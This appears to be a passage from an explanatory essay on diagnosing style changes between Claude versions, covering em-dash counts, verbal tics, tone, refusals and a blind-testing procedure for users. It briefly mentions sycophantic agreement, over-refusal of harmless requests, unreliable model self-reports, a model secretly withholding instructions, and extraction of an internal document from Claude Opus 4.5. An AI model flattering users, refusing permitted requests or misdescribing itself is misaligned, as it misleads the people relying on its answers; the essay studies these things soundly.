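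Other users had similar trouble. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows Reddit discussions, reported on August 20 that users had complained about Opus 5's writing in three threads within 24 hours. One developer said that the model's sentences barely made sense and that Fable didn't have the problem. But Confluence (2026) called the same style unmistakable in Fable 5 as well as in Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

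Slhck suspects that the style comes from reinforcement learning focused on editing code, where it makes sense to describe only what changed. This would fit Deng's remark that other coding agents write in the same way. But those agents could also have learned the style from text that Claude wrote. cmart believes the Chinese model Kimi K3 did (*Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, 2026). Either explanation would account for the style appearing in several models, so its spread doesn't favour one over the other.

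A model's voice can be distinctive without being deliberate. OpenAI's goblins made its models distinctive, although nobody had wanted them. Cmart also argues that Claude's voice must be at least partly deliberate because GPT-5 and Gemma 4 write more normally, but that difference could be accidental too.

Several people have measured how Claude's style changed when Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 in September 2026. *AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 topics. For 1,000 of those topics, a model scored each article from 0 to 100 for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that the average fell from 16.75 for Opus 5 to 10.57 for Opus 5.5, compared with 6.65 for people.

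The scores have two weaknesses as evidence about Claudish. Opus 5 assigned them, and it may not judge its own style as a human reader would. The scored texts were general articles, whereas most of the complaints came from people using Claude to write software.

How often a model uses em dashes depends heavily on the task as well as the version. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used 0.015. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, found 15.2 and 0.8, according to Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*. The rate fell by about 95% or more in both comparisons, which is convincing evidence of a change between versions. But Opus 5 used em dashes about five times as often in Arena's chats as in Graphite's articles, so a user who compared one model's chats with another's articles could mistake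 an effect of the task for an effect of training.

lalitm's *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes a session in which a user switched from Fable to Opus 5 without changing the task, the instructions or anything else. Fable had written 11 em dashes in its code comments, whereas Opus 5 wrote double hyphens. The change of model is therefore the best explanation for the difference.

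Anthropic has acknowledged the complaints about clarity. Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that the company said Opus 5.5 wrote more clearly, after feedback that Opus 5's answers were sometimes hard to follow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) makes the same claim for both 5.5 models. These statements show what Anthropic intended for the new versions, but the company doesn't seem to have explained how the old ones acquired the style. Graphite's chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, guesses that developers test for well-known habits and try to remove them, but Franzen notes that the analysis can't determine which training decisions caused the changes.

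### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the model why it changed is unlikely to reveal the cause. A model has no record of its training to consult, and it has no access to an older version's replies unless someone includes them in the conversation. It produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text. When a user asks why it has become so cold, it may accept the premise and answer that it now values directness. If it would give that answer 60% of the time whatever the cause, the answer would multiply all three products in the worked example by 0.6 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

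The model may also repeat other people's theories. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'*, Amanda Askell of Anthropic says that newer Claude models have learned from public discussion of earlier ones, including complaints that the company had "nerfed" them (made them worse). A model trained on such complaints could repeat them as if they described its own history.

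Experiments give further reasons to be cautious about such inferences. Maiya and colleagues judged their models by their replies because self-descriptions had proved unreliable. Most of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained with inoculation prompting rarely called themselves Hitler unless the prompt included the instruction used in training. The weights were the same with and without the instruction, so a user who saw only one kind of answer could not have told what the model had learned.

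In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, Mowshowitz gives a similar warning about asking models about their inner experiences. He thinks the circumstances of a conversation strongly affect the answers, and that people can mistake one side of a model for its true self.

A model's self-descriptions are sometimes right. The "bad boy" persona that o3-mini mentioned in its reasoning was a real clue to its character, though it didn't show which reward was responsible. The document that Richard Weiss got from Claude Opus 4.5 was also genuine, but he couldn't be sure until Askell confirmed it.

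A model's answer about its own style is more useful for suggesting what to measure than for explaining why it writes that way. For example, Confluence published Claude's own list of its verbal habits, which included "load-bearing". Anyone with saved conversations can count that word, but they can't use the count to check a claim about why Claude uses it.

Models can report instructions in their system prompt more reliably than facts about their training, because the prompt is part of the text they are processing. But a model may invent an instruction, or keep the real ones secret because it was told to, so comparing its answer with a published prompt is safer than relying on the answer alone.

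### What common changes support

The wording of a reply can suggest a problem that isn't there. Jadhav describes a July 2025 exchange in which Claude Code asked a user whether to delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code replied, "You're absolutely right!" An instruction can't be right or wrong, so the phrase had become an empty opening and was not, by itself, evidence that Claude would agree with a false claim. To test that, a user has to say something false and see whether Claude agrees.

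| Observation | Conclusion it supports | Conclusion it doesn't support | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tic | Training or instructions now favour the phrase, perhaps by accident | The developer wanted the phrase, or the model has become less accurate | Count the phrase in old and new answers to the same prompts |
| More flattery | The model now praises users more readily | The model will give way when the user is wrong | Present a flawed draft as your own, then as a stranger's, in separate chats |
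| Shorter answers | The version, instructions or settings now favour brevity | The model knows less or has become less helpful | Ask for full detail and check whether the missing facts return |
| More refusals | Some part of the service now blocks more requests of this kind | The developer has trained the model to be stricter about everything | Repeat the request in several new chats and look for notices about filters or a change of model |
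| A colder tone | The model, its instructions or the conversation now produces less warmth | The model has become less accurate, or more honest | Use a neutral prompt in a temporary chat, with the preset set to default |

A refusal may come from a classifier rather than the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model rarely refused harmless requests in tests, but the company was still working to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. Digital Trends reports that the service also passes certain cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and some biology requests to Opus 5. A user who asks about a virus may therefore get a reply in an older model's style.

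The user's tone can also affect the replies. According to IBTimes UK, Askell believes that harsh or critical messages make Claude more cautious and apologetic. If she is right, someone who is annoyed with a new version will write harsher prompts and get worse replies. This is one reason to test with prompts written before the update.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that an output style in Claude Code only adds or replaces instructions. Selecting one, such as the "Concise" option that Anthropic added in August 2026, doesn't retrain the model, so users can't infer anything about its training from the shorter answers that follow.

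### A procedure for users

1. **Save prompts and answers before an update.** About 20 prompts from ordinary use are enough to start with. They should include a request for feedback on weak work, a sensitive but harmless question, and a question that contains a mistake. Record the date, model name, settings and language. If the old version is still available, save several answers to each prompt.

2. **Repeat each prompt in new chats.** Turn off memory and custom instructions, keep the reasoning setting the same, and collect at least five answers per prompt from each version. This will reveal only large changes, since small ones need hundreds or thousands of answers. If the API offers the same snapshot, repeat the prompts there without a system prompt.

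3. **Compare the answers blind.** Write down the suspected change first. Then have someone else remove the version names and shuffle pairs of answers to ten different prompts, and pick the answer in each pair that seems to come from the new version. A person who is only guessing will get nine or more right about 1% of the time. A good score shows that the versions differ, but not why.

4. **Read the release notes and any published prompts.** Check whether the developer announced a new model, prompt, setting or memory feature around the date of the change. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, though not for Claude Code. If the prompt changed on the same day as the tone, try the old and new texts with the same snapshot through the API.

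5. **Test accuracy or conduct separately.** Use tasks with answers you can check, and choose them from the work for which you rely on the model. Ask some questions neutrally, then again with a wrong answer stated as your own belief. For programming, run the code and read what it changed. Score these results without regard to tone, so that a friendly wrong answer counts as wrong and a curt correct one counts as correct.
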